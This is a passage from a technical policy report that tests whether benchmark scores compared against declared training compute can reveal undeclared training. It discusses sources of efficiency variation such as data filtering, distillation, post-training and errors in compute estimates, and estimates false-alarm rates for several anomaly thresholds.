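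Ten versions of one base model also share its architecture, its training data and any error in its compute figure, so they resemble one observation more than ten. Fine-tuning can also change a score without changing the recorded compute. Some of the spread in the full sample therefore comes from other people's changes to finished models, whereas a regulator would usually examine the developer's own release. Mertens and colleagues allow for correlated errors within each developer when calculating standard errors, but this does not make the percentiles more reliable.

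The results depend on whether the sample contains base models or post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues found that among base models, one trained with more compute could often score lower than one trained with less. After post-training, the best attainable scores rose much more consistently with compute. Comparing base models would therefore produce more cases in which extra compute seems not to have improved scores, so an inspector should compare post-trained models only with other post-trained models.

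The scores were not all produced the same way either. Mertens and colleagues took scores for 87 additional models from TIGER-Lab, which created MMLU-Pro and includes some developer-reported results in its ranking. For MATH Level 5, most models' prompts included four worked examples before each question, but prompts for the 11 models added from Epoch AI's data included none. Differences like these widen the spread in scores even when compute and skill are the same.

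Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they use a lot of compute after training, which the study's data don't capture. Adding the ten models back did not change the decomposition of the variation, but progress at the frontier then depended somewhat less on training compute. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, and ten models are too few to show how widely reasoning models differ.

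### Epoch AI's fits on two harder tests

In Epoch AI's data, scores rise by about 17 percentage points on MATH Level 5 and about 12 on GPQA Diamond with each tenfold increase in training compute (Denain, 2025, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*). MATH Level 5 scores also varied much more around the trend, consistent with the wider spread that Mertens and colleagues found on that benchmark.

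Denain gives no figure for the noise, so we can't tell from his slopes alone how unusual a given score is. But we can use them to convert a gap in points into compute. A model 10 points above the trend would have a compute factor of about 7 on GPQA Diamond and 4 on MATH Level 5. Conversely, a 41-fold difference in efficiency would put two models with equal compute 19 points apart on GPQA Diamond, and a 186-fold difference would put them 39 points apart on MATH Level 5 (own arithmetic, assuming that the spreads carry over to his data and that the trends are straight lines).

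Denain notes that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models with the same compute on both tests. His trends omit o1 and many other top performers because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them.

### Pairs of models with nearly equal compute

The classic comparison is between two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, which used about the same training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and was the better model.

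The table compares this pair with more recent ones. The scores are Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) values up to December 2025, taken from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The last column converts each ECI gap into a difference in training compute, using the slopes calculated earlier of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.1. These conversions are our own and ignore the small differences in compute within each pair.

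| Lower-scoring model | Higher-scoring model | Compute (FLOP) | Months between releases | ECI | Gap as a compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (Dec 2021) | Chinchilla (Mar 2022) | 5.0 and 5.9 × 10^23 | 4 | 104.0 and 111.0 | 3 to 7 |
| Llama 3.1-70B (Jul 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B (Sep 2024) | 6.3 and 7.8 × 10^24 | 2 | 125.1 and 129.3 | 2 to 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version (Mar 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 3.3 and 4 × 10^24 | 2 | 136.5 and 139.3 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
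| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Sep 2025) | 4 and 3.8 × 10^24 | 8 | 139.3 and 144.7 | 2 to 5 |
| Llama 2-70B (Jul 2023) | Phi-4 (Dec 2024) | both 8.4 × 10^23 | 17 | 113.6 and 130.8 | 14 to 140 |
| PaLM 540B (Apr 2022) | Gemma 3 27B (Mar 2025) | 2.5 and 2.3 × 10^24 | 35 | 114.6 and 130.7 | 12 to 100 |

The DeepSeek compute figures are outside estimates. The V3 estimate comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and may not cover the March update. The R1 estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The V3.2-Exp estimate is also Epoch AI's, as cited by a commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The other figures are this report's own calculations, using the 6ND formula and the developers' published parameter and token counts.

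In the three pairs released within four months of each other, the better model performs as if it had been trained with at most about seven times the compute of the weaker one. This is roughly what we would expect from the Mertens study. If models vary as widely as its 41-fold gap implies, about half of random pairs with equal compute should differ by a factor of more than 4 (own calculation, assuming a lognormal distribution). The two pairs released more than a year apart differ by at least a factor of 12. Phi-4 would have looked highly suspicious without an adjustment for release date.

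Six hand-picked pairs can't show how common such gaps are, and none includes a 2026 release. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are wide, from 82 to 110 for Gopher and from 90 to 116 for Chinchilla, so the two models' ECI values alone don't prove that Chinchilla is better. The intervals overlap in the three pairs released closest together, but not in the three released eight or more months apart.

The same table of ECI values also includes models with similar scores but very different training compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.2, and the version of DeepSeek-V3 released a month later scored 136.5. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts GPT-4.5's compute at about 115 times DeepSeek-V3's. At the Llama slopes, that much extra compute would normally add 16 to 31 points (own arithmetic), but the two models differ by only 0.7.

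### Reasoning models

Measurements that include reasoning models are fewer and rougher. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It puts o1, released five weeks earlier, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but calls that figure a speculative guess. o1 scores 3 points higher than R1 on ECI, whereas ten times the compute would ordinarily add 8 to 15 points. If the guess is right, R1 was four to six times as efficient as o1 (own arithmetic).

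The LessWrong analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, including reasoning models. It compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each capability level, the author fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. At a score of 40, the fitted compute falls about sixfold between January and September 2025. At 45, it falls more than 300-fold between February and September (calculated here from the published yearly rates).

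Such a jump between neighbouring levels suggests that individual models strongly influence the result. One of them is xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI considers probably inefficient for its size. The author found that leaving it out lowers the slope of the line at its level from about 4.5 tenfold reductions a year to 3.5, so Grok 3 explains only part of the steepness. Some of the earlier scores are also estimates by Artificial Analysis, and the author could not determine how they were made.

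Open models from late 2025 also differ widely. According to Epoch AI, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. By the 6ND formula, a sixth of the tokens at the same number of parameters means about a sixth of the compute (own arithmetic).

A reasoning model's score also depends on how the tester runs the model. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it reasons before answering and 41 when it doesn't. Its training compute is the same either way. A regulator that compared the score of 50 with a baseline built from models answering directly would mistake the effect of extra computation during the test for a sign of undeclared training.

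## Why do models with the same compute differ?

Many ordinary training decisions change a model's score without changing its compute. Researchers can measure the effect of one decision by training models that differ only in that decision. The best evidence of this kind is about the choice of training data, and measurements of the other causes are rougher.

### Choosing the training data

Developers take most of their training text from the web and filter it, because models learn very little from much of it. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, measured how much compute filtering saves. They trained 53 models on each of 11 versions of the training data, using between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP per model. For each version, they fitted a curve of accuracy against compute. The curves let them calculate a compute multiplier,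 which is how many times as much compute a model trained on unfiltered text needs to match the accuracy of one trained on filtered text.

Their own filter selects text that resembles benchmark questions. It converts benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the documents by how close they are to each example. A document's score is its best rank across all the examples. A simple classifier learns to predict these scores and then scores the whole collection, and the filter keeps the top 10% of the text.

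The table shows multipliers for one large web collection. MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, has exam-style questions. ARC-Easy has school science questions, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what a word in a sentence refers to.

| Filter | Average of ten tests | MMLU | ARC-Easy | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
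| Standard quality filter | 2.6 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Text resembling 39 other benchmarks | 3.1 | 7.9 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Text resembling the ten tests | 4.7 | 5.7 | 17.9 | 9.7 | 1.9 |

Filtering that isn't aimed at the tests therefore gains a factor of about 3 on average, and more than 10 on school science. An auditor who used only ARC-Easy, with a baseline built from unfiltered models, would flag an honest developer for using a standard filter. Most developers already filter, so it is more relevant to compare filters. Compared with the standard filter, the filter aimed at the ten tests gained a factor of 1.8 on this collection and 2.5 on a second collection, Nemotron-CC.

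These gains may be smaller near the legal thresholds. Mizrahi and colleagues found that larger models do better with a looser filter. On Nemotron-CC, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23. Extending their fitted curves to 10^25 FLOP gives a best share of about 70% on Nemotron-CC but only about 19% on the other collection (own arithmetic), so the extrapolation is unreliable. The supply of text is a firmer limit on strict filtering, because the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens, whereas large commercial models train on more than 15 trillion.

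### Training towards the test

A developer can also choose training data to raise its model's score on one test. Mizrahi and colleagues built a separate data filter for each of their ten tests and used each to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. Models scored 53.0% on MMLU when the filter targeted MMLU, 48.9% when it targeted all ten tests together, and 26.2% when it targeted LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. If MMLU has the same slope as MMLU-Pro, the step from 48.9% to 53.0% is equivalent to about doubling the compute (own arithmetic). The 26.2% score is too close to guessing to convert meaningfully.

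These gains did not require leaked test questions. Removing text that overlapped with the tests changed the average score by only 0.2 points, and filters built from the benchmarks' practice questions worked as well as filters built from the test questions. A score could therefore be inflated even if an auditor found no copied questions in the training data.

Testing on other benchmarks can reveal that a model's training data was targeted at particular tests. In a longer run, with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, the model whose data resembled the ten tests averaged 66.5% on them, compared with 63.3% for a model trained on unfiltered text. On the 39 other benchmarks both averaged 44.2%, so the apparent gain in efficiency did not extend to them. An auditor should therefore include tests that developers have had no reason to target.

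Another remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task material before comparing scores, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed in *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024). They argue that one model family may seem superior to another only because its developer had already included more of that material in training. *Train-before-test harmonizes language model rankings* (2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that different benchmarks rank models more consistently after this fine-tuning. In a compute comparison, it should shrink the part of each residual that comes from familiarity with the task. However, the auditor would need permission to fine-tune the model, not just to query it.

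Zhang and colleagues looked for statistical evidence of test-specific training by comparing 90 models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems. MATH-500 is older than all the models, while the questions from AIME 2025, a school competition, became public in February 2025. If developers had trained on the AIME questions, models released after that date should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. The later models did do slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), which does not rule out modest inflation of their scores.

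The inflation can be very large in individual cases. Someone fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and published the result as "Benchmaxx". It scores 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base score 36% and 8%. According to Zhang and colleagues, only 2% of models trained with 10^24 FLOP exceed 70% on BBH. By my arithmetic, a model with a billion parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but I suspect from the name that the model was tuned to score well on benchmarks. The compute factor calculated from its scores would be very large, and hidden compute would be a poor explanation for it.

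### Post-training

Most released models have been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and how much this raises scores depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their best post-trained versions. The gains were largest on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. They were much smaller on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MUSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. The pattern was the same for small and large training runs.

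A plausible reason is that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in the main training run and learn how to use it in post-training. This would also help explain why efficiency varies more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. It makes a knowledge test the better basis for auditors to compare models, because a good post-training recipe distorts its scores less.

The leaderboard comparison was not a controlled experiment, and choosing the best version of each base model exaggerates the typical gain. Llama 3 8B has 633 entries in the data, while some other base models have only about ten. The best of 633 attempts will usually beat the best of ten, even if every developer is equally skilled.

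Ordinary post-training uses little compute compared with the main run. For some of their models, Mertens and colleagues had separate token counts for the two stages, and including the fine-tuning tokens made almost no difference to their regression. Their sample excluded reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning can take far more compute. If a developer leaves that stage out of a declaration that should include it, the resulting high score is a sign of undeclared training.

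### Distillation

Distillation raises a model's residual because the model benefits from compute used to train a stronger model. The stronger model's outputs pass on some of what it learned from a huge amount of text, in a form that is easier to learn from than raw web pages. If the declaration rules exclude the stronger model's training, the compute factor is high even though the declared compute is accurate.

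Mizrahi and colleagues measured a related effect, that of training on rephrased text. They used Nemotron-CC, which contains 1.9 trillion tokens of web text rephrased by a language model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of the original pages, and an identical model on the same amount of rephrased text.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 55.6% | 28.8% |
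| Rephrased by a language model | 60.6% | 55.4% |

In the same set of experiments, training on ten times as many tokens raised the ten-test average by 5.4 points on the full Nemotron-CC and by 7.3 on the other collection. A gain of 5 points is therefore equivalent to using about five to eight times the compute (own arithmetic). Rephrasing accounts for only part of the gain, because Nemotron-CC includes five rephrased versions of its best pages but only one of its worst, which also gives the rephrased text a larger share of good material.

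Under the European rules, a developer doesn't have to count the compute used to produce this text, because the dataset is public. If a model with 12 billion parameters did the rewriting, at two operations per parameter for each token written, the 1.9 trillion tokens took about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is eight times the compute of the training run that benefited from the text (own arithmetic).

Nvidia's Minitron 4B shows how much the counting rule can matter for distillation in the stricter sense. Nvidia removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4 15B, and trained what was left to reproduce the original's predictions. It reported needing up to 40 times fewer training tokens than starting from scratch. This retraining used 94 billion tokens, or about 10^21.4 FLOP by the 6ND formula, which is also the figure Mertens and colleagues use for Minitron. The parent model, trained on 8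 trillion tokens, took about 300 times as much compute (own arithmetic from Nvidia's published counts). Some of the 61-fold efficiency that their regression attributes to Nvidia may therefore come from the parent's compute.

Epoch AI's compute figures, by contrast, include the training of any pretrained model that a developer used as a component, so its total for Minitron would presumably include the parent model's training compute. An auditor who mixed the two conventions in one baseline could create a 300-fold anomaly even if nobody had misreported anything.

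A developer could also train a large parent model in secret, never release it, and distil it into a small model for which it declares little compute. Whether this breaks the rules depends on whether they count the parent's compute, but the small model would score equally high either way.

### Optimisers, architecture and model size

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of training text. The largest reported compute savings from Muon, a recent optimiser, are about twofold over AdamW, the long-standing default. Changes to the architecture can also save compute. For example, the inactive parameters in a sparse model store knowledge without adding to the 6ND estimate. Such an improvement sets its developer apart while it stays secret, but once the developer publishes it, others adopt it and the baseline rises. Software that keeps chips busier saves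 time and money but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't affect the compute factor if the developer counts operations correctly.

Developers also choose how to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. Mizrahi and colleagues describe the trade-off with a standard formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

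Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. For unfiltered Nemotron-CC text, the fitted values are E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 233, α ≈ 0.30, B ≈ 793 and β ≈ 0.33. A developer with a fixed compute budget can increase N only by reducing D. In the experiments, loss was lowest at about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter.

Most developers use far more tokens than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. This takes extra training compute, which the formula can estimate. The last column gives each model's training compute as a multiple of what a model with the best balance would need to reach the same loss (own arithmetic).

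| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to the best balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 210 | 2 |
| 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | about 3,800 | 13 |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 110 |

The European Commission lists the two smaller models among its examples with similar training compute, but by this formula the one with 2.6 billion parameters would look almost nine times as efficient as the other. That figure is rough, because no model in the fit was trained on more than 152 billion tokens, but the direction is clear. A baseline built mostly from small models with very long training runs will make a developer with a more balanced design look suspiciously efficient.

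### Chance

Even two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models, because each starts from different random parameter values and sees the text in a different order. Mizrahi and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model ten times to measure this. The standard deviation of the scores across runs was 1.1 percentage points on MMLU and 0.24 points on the average of all ten tests.

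At a score of 48.9%, a difference of 1.1 points on MMLU corresponds to about a 1.2-fold difference in compute, again using the MMLU-Pro slope. By my own arithmetic, which assumes a lognormal spread, chance variation of this size would account for only about 2% of the variance behind the 41-fold gap between individual models. Larger models may behave differently, but Mizrahi and colleagues considered ten repeats of a longer run too expensive.

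Deliberate choices matter more, especially in combination. Suppose a developer uses the filter aimed at the ten tests, a better optimiser and a balanced model size, which improve efficiency by factors of 4.7, 2 and 2 respectively. If the gains multiply, which nobody has tested for this combination, that developer is about 19 times as efficient as one that does none of the three (own arithmetic). The average developer already does some of them, so the compute factor against a realistic baseline would be smaller, but it could still exceed a threshold of 5 without any undeclared training.

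### Errors in the compute figures

A model can also look efficient because someone has underestimated its compute. A developer under investigation supplies its own figure, but most baselines depend at least partly on outside estimates.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations, and uses chip time when it lacks the details to do so. It then often has to assume the chips' utilisation, which is typically 30 to 50% of peak speed in large training runs.

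Different counting conventions can also cause errors. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one step, which Epoch AI counts as two operations. A source that counts it as one will report half as much compute. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning compute separately. Comparing a cumulative declaration under European law with a baseline that leaves out fine-tuning makes the new model look less efficient than it is and violations harder to detect.

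Epoch AI grades each entry by how far off it might be, with 90% confidence:

- **Confident** means within a factor of 3. Figures that a developer reports directly belong here, as do estimates where only the chips' utilisation is unknown.
- **Likely** means within a factor of 10. For a model called MedBERT, the developers gave the chip and the training time but not the number format, which could change the result fourfold.
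- **Speculative** means within a factor of about 31. The figure for GPT-4 has this grade because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

The grade covers parameter count, dataset size and compute, and reflects whichever is least certain. The compute figure may therefore be more certain than the grade indicates.

The estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5 in Mertens and colleagues' data looks wrong. It is about eight times the highest estimate Epoch AI had published for any model by September 2025, roughly 5 × 10^26. It also implies an implausibly long training run. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need more than three years for that many operations, or more than a year and a half with a number format that doubles their speed. The alternative estimate of 3.8 × 10^26 would take the same chips about 110 days at the original speed (own arithmetic).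 I would use the lower figure or leave the model out.

### How noise makes the slope too flat

Random errors in compute also flatten the baseline, because overestimated models move to the right on the chart, where their scores look low, and underestimated ones move to the left, where their scores look high. If the errors are unrelated to the models' true compute, and compute is the only predictor, the flattening follows a simple rule:

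fitted slope = true slope × (variance of true log-compute ÷ variance of recorded log-compute)

Errors increase the variance in the denominator, so the fraction falls below one. If every figure were too low by the same proportion, the line would move sideways without changing slope.

In the data of Mertens and colleagues, recorded compute at the 95th percentile is 1,321 times that at the 5th. If the base-10 logarithm of compute is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.95. The table shows how errors as large as Epoch AI's grades allow would affect a sample with that spread. The second column gives the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of apparent efficiency if all the models were equally efficient. The last column uses the earlier example of a score of 60% where the baseline predicts 40%. All the figures are this report's calculations.

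| Error in every compute figure | Apparent efficiency gap from errors alone | Share of the true slope that remains | True slope behind a fitted 0.789 | Compute factor in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 0.79 | 11 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 5.5 | 91% | 0.87 | 9 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 36 | 59% | 1.34 | 4 |

A sample of only "Likely" figures could therefore show a 36-fold efficiency gap even if all the developers were equally efficient. Mertens and colleagues took most of their figures from published counts, so their sample should be closer to the first two rows. If their errors were as large as in the second row, removing them would reduce the 41-fold gap to about 27-fold (own arithmetic). The flattening could be somewhat worse than the table shows, because their regression also adjusts for developer and release date, which removes some of the real variation in compute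 but little of the noise.

Large proprietary models are the bigger problem because their compute figures are the least certain and they are at the end of the line, where an error changes the slope most. A line drawn through just Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 illustrates the effect. With 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, the slope is 0.69 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. With 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, it is 0.95, and the compute factor in the example falls from 15 to 7 (own arithmetic). At a threshold of 10, whether the model in the example is flagged would depend on which GPT-4.5 estimate is used.

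### What an auditor could measure and remove

An auditor can correct for some of these causes using only the declared figures or a wider choice of tests. For others, the auditor would need the developer's training data or code, and could then train small models to measure how efficient the methods are. The results might not hold at the scale of the model under investigation. The table starts with the causes that are easiest to correct for.

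| Cause | Measured size, as a compute factor unless stated | Can an auditor measure it? | Can an auditor remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.2 for one standard deviation on MMLU | Yes, by repeating small runs | Mostly, by averaging many tests |
| Errors in baseline compute | Up to 3, 10 or 31, depending on the grade | Roughly, from the confidence grades | Mostly, by using only models with published counts |
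| Balance of model size and data | 2 to about 110 in the three examples | Yes, from declared parameters and tokens | Mostly, by comparing models with a similar balance |
| Training towards the test | About 1.5 on average beyond general filtering, and far more on single tests | Yes, with unfamiliar tests | Mostly, by using those tests or giving all models the same practice |
| Post-training | Large score gains on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, small ones on MMLU-Pro | Yes, if the developer provides the base model | Partly, by relying on knowledge tests |
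| Distillation | About 5 to 8 for rephrased text, including some effect of selection | Only with records of where the training text came from | Partly, by adding the parent model's compute if it is known |
| Data selection | About 3 on average over unfiltered text | Only by training small models on the developer's data | Hardly, because the gain changes with scale |
| Optimiser and architecture | Up to about 2 for one optimiser | Only by training small models with the developer's code | Hardly, if the methods are secret |

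## How many past models would a given threshold have flagged?

The direct way to answer this is to back-test the threshold by applying it to past releases, using only the information available when each one came out, and counting how many it flags. Nobody appears to have published a back-test of a compute-factor threshold. The closest is Zhang and colleagues' test of their quantile boundaries, the curves that 98% of models should score below at each level of compute. They fitted a boundary to the models of one period, then counted how many models of the next period scored above it.

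### Boundaries fitted on one period and checked on the next

The main test uses models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, scored on six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. For each of the three pairs of neighbouring periods, they compared only models in the range of compute that both periods covered, so they didn't have to extrapolate any boundary.

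If nearly all the models were honestly declared, a 98% boundary works as an anomaly threshold with an intended false-positive rate of 2%. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the benchmarks where the boundary works best, the share of later models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call this stable, since they aim to tell developers what score to expect. A regulator would find it less stable, because the threshold could flag anywhere from none of the models to 4% of them, twice the intended rate.

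More models than intended scored above the boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The excess was largest in the first pair, which compared models from July to September 2024 with a boundary fitted to all earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the S-shaped curve with three alternatives. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between the intended 98% and the share of models actually below the boundary. They measured this distance separately in several ranges of compute, then averaged over all six benchmarks and all three pairs.

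| Shape of the boundary | Error on the period used for fitting | Error on the next period |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all models, ignoring compute | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| S-shaped curve | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The S-curve did best on new models, but the share of models above its boundary still differed from the intended 2% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. When a boundary is too high, the error can't exceed two points, because the share above it can't fall below zero. An average of 2.2 therefore means that at least one boundary was too low, with more than 4% of models above it (own arithmetic). Even on the models used for fitting, the share above the boundary in a given range of compute was typically off by nearly two points.

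The largest errors on MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5 and IFEval were also concentrated in a few ranges of medium to high compute. Even if the overall false-positive rate is 2%, the rate could therefore be higher among larger models, which are the ones a compute rule is meant to cover.

### The 2,400 newer models

After the leaderboard closed, Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 more open models released from April 2024 to March 2026, although an appendix table that sorts these models by base model adds up to only 1,346. They chose some for their popularity on Hugging Face and others by hand from well-known laboratories' releases in late 2025. On most benchmarks, the old boundaries still lay above the best new scores. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where the boundary had risen at the high-compute end but hardly moved for smaller models.

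This is encouraging, because popular models are probably better than average and should be harder to keep below a line. However, most of the new models are small. Of the base models named in the appendix table, Qwen2.5-32B used the most training compute, about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula (own arithmetic). On the leaderboard, none of the base models with at least ten entries in a period reached 10^25 FLOP. The test therefore provides little evidence about false alarms near the European threshold, and none about the American one.

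Benchmaxx, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, is one example of a flagged model. It scores 83% on BBH, while the next-best version scores 36%. Its score is above the 98% boundary even at 10^24 FLOP, about 15 times the base model's training compute, so its compute factor relative to the boundary is more than 15 (own arithmetic from Meta's published counts). Zhang and colleagues observe that several teams usually reproduce a genuine improvement in methods, while an isolated spike may come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked questions. An inspector can likewise compare a flagged model with other developers' versions of the same base model. If they score just as well, the base model is probably the reason, and if only the flagged model scores that high, the fine-tuning probably is.

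### Flags expected from the 41-fold gap

A threshold set at a quantile flags a fixed share of models, but a regulator who instead fixes the compute factor has to estimate that share. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold efficiency gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, which allows a rough estimate if residuals are normally distributed on a log scale.

The base-10 logarithm of 41 is 1.61, so the two percentiles are 1.61 orders of magnitude apart. In a normal distribution they are 2.56 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation is therefore

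1.61 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.63 orders of magnitude

or a factor of about 4.3. A threshold of 10 is one order of magnitude above the average, which is 1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59 standard deviations, and 5.6% of a normal distribution lies above that point. Among the 122 models from major developers, 5.6% is about seven.

The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds. The last two columns use wider spreads from earlier in this report, the roughly 90-fold gap that remains without adjusting for the developer and the 186-fold gap on MATH Level 5. I calculated all the figures myself.

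| Anomaly threshold | Standard deviations above average | Share flagged | Expected flags among 122 models | Share flagged without a developer adjustment | Share flagged on MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76 | 22% | 27 | 27% | 29% |
| 5 | 1.11 | 13% | 16 | 18% | 21% |
| 10 | 1.59 | 5.6% | 7 | 9.5% | 13% |
| 30 | 2.35 | 0.9% | 1 | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.18 | 0.07% | 0 | 0.4% | 1.2% |

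A threshold of 3 would flag more than a fifth of models, so it is unusable on its own. The threshold would have to be about 20 to flag only 2%, as the quantile boundaries are meant to.

The choice of benchmark matters about as much as the choice of threshold. A threshold of 30 on MATH Level 5 would flag almost as many models as a threshold of 10 on MMLU-Pro. Flagging any model that exceeds the threshold on at least one of several benchmarks can flag more models still. If six benchmarks each flagged 2% of models, the total would be between 2%, if the same models exceeded every threshold, and 12%, if no model exceeded more than one.

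The table covers only models released by successful developers. To qualify as a major developer, most firms needed more than three models in the data and at least one with a corrected MMLU-Pro score above 30%. Mertens and colleagues added OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because those firms had released well-known, high-performing models. The table leaves out firms that tried and failed to build a good model, and models that developers never released.

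### Why the high thresholds would probably flag more

The 41-fold gap describes the middle 80% of models, but the higher thresholds depend on the top 1% or less. The normal curve is only a guess about how those top models are distributed, and it is probably too optimistic, for three reasons.

Some causes of a high score can have a large effect on their own. Distillation from a parent model can save a developer most of the compute, as it did for Nvidia's Minitron, and training on benchmark questions can greatly inflate a model's scores. A normal distribution fits best when many small influences add up, so it may fit less well here.

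Developers also differ in how consistent their models are. If some firms' models cluster tightly and others' vary widely, the combined distribution has a narrow middle and long tails, even if each firm's models follow a normal curve. A single mistake in a compute figure, such as leaving out a stage of training, can also shift a model's position in the distribution by a factor of ten.

Benchmaxx illustrates how badly a normal curve can underestimate the frequency of extreme models. Its factor of more than 15 relative to the boundary becomes about 300 relative to the average, if BBH has the same spread as MMLU-Pro. A normal curve with that spread would produce such a model less than once in 20,000 entries (own arithmetic), but the leaderboard had only a few thousand.

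Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom can illustrate how much this could matter. It is bell-shaped like the normal curve it replaces here but has much fatter tails, and it is scaled to give the same 41-fold gap (own arithmetic). The real distribution may have another shape.

| Anomaly threshold | Share flagged, normal curve | Share flagged, fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 20% |
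| 5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 30 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 1.3% |

The estimates for thresholds up to 10 hardly depend on the shape of the tail. At a threshold of 30, the fat-tailed curve gives three times as many flags as the normal curve, and at 100 it gives about 18 times as many. Raising the threshold therefore protects honest developers less than the normal curve suggests.

### The best of many honest models

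A regulator is unlikely to examine models at random. Attention goes to the release that looks most surprising, and the most surprising of many honest models will look very efficient indeed. For 100 draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, that corresponds to a compute factor of

10^(2.51 × 0.63) ≈ 38

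So if developers honestly declared 100 models of typical variety, we should expect the best to look about 38 times as efficient as the average. The expected factor is about 9 for the best of ten models and about 110 for the best of 1,000. At a threshold of 30, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 honestly declared models is about 61% (own arithmetic, treating the models as independent).

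With the fat-tailed curve, the best of 100 models would have a factor above 360 half the time, compared with about 35 for the normal curve. If the fat-tailed curve is right, a claim that some model needed a hundredth of the usual compute is weak evidence of anything, unless someone had reason to single out that model before seeing its score.

### A small back-test on 2024 releases

This report's own very small back-test uses Epoch AI's published MATH Level 5 scores and compute estimates. The baseline is a straight line fitted to the log-odds of the scores of the five models in the data that have compute figures and came out by April 2024: GPT-4, Mistral Large, Qwen1.5-72B and the two sizes of Llama 3. Its slope is 0.61 per tenfold increase in compute. The table compares this baseline with the seven models that followed between June and September. The answers are not multiple-choice, so the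 scores need no correction for guessing.

| Model | Released in 2024 | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Actual score | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June | 2.1 × 10^24 | 15% | 23% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June | 4.3 × 10^23 | 10% | 18% | 12 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27% | 45% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | July | 7.9 × 10^24 | 20% | 39% | 38 |
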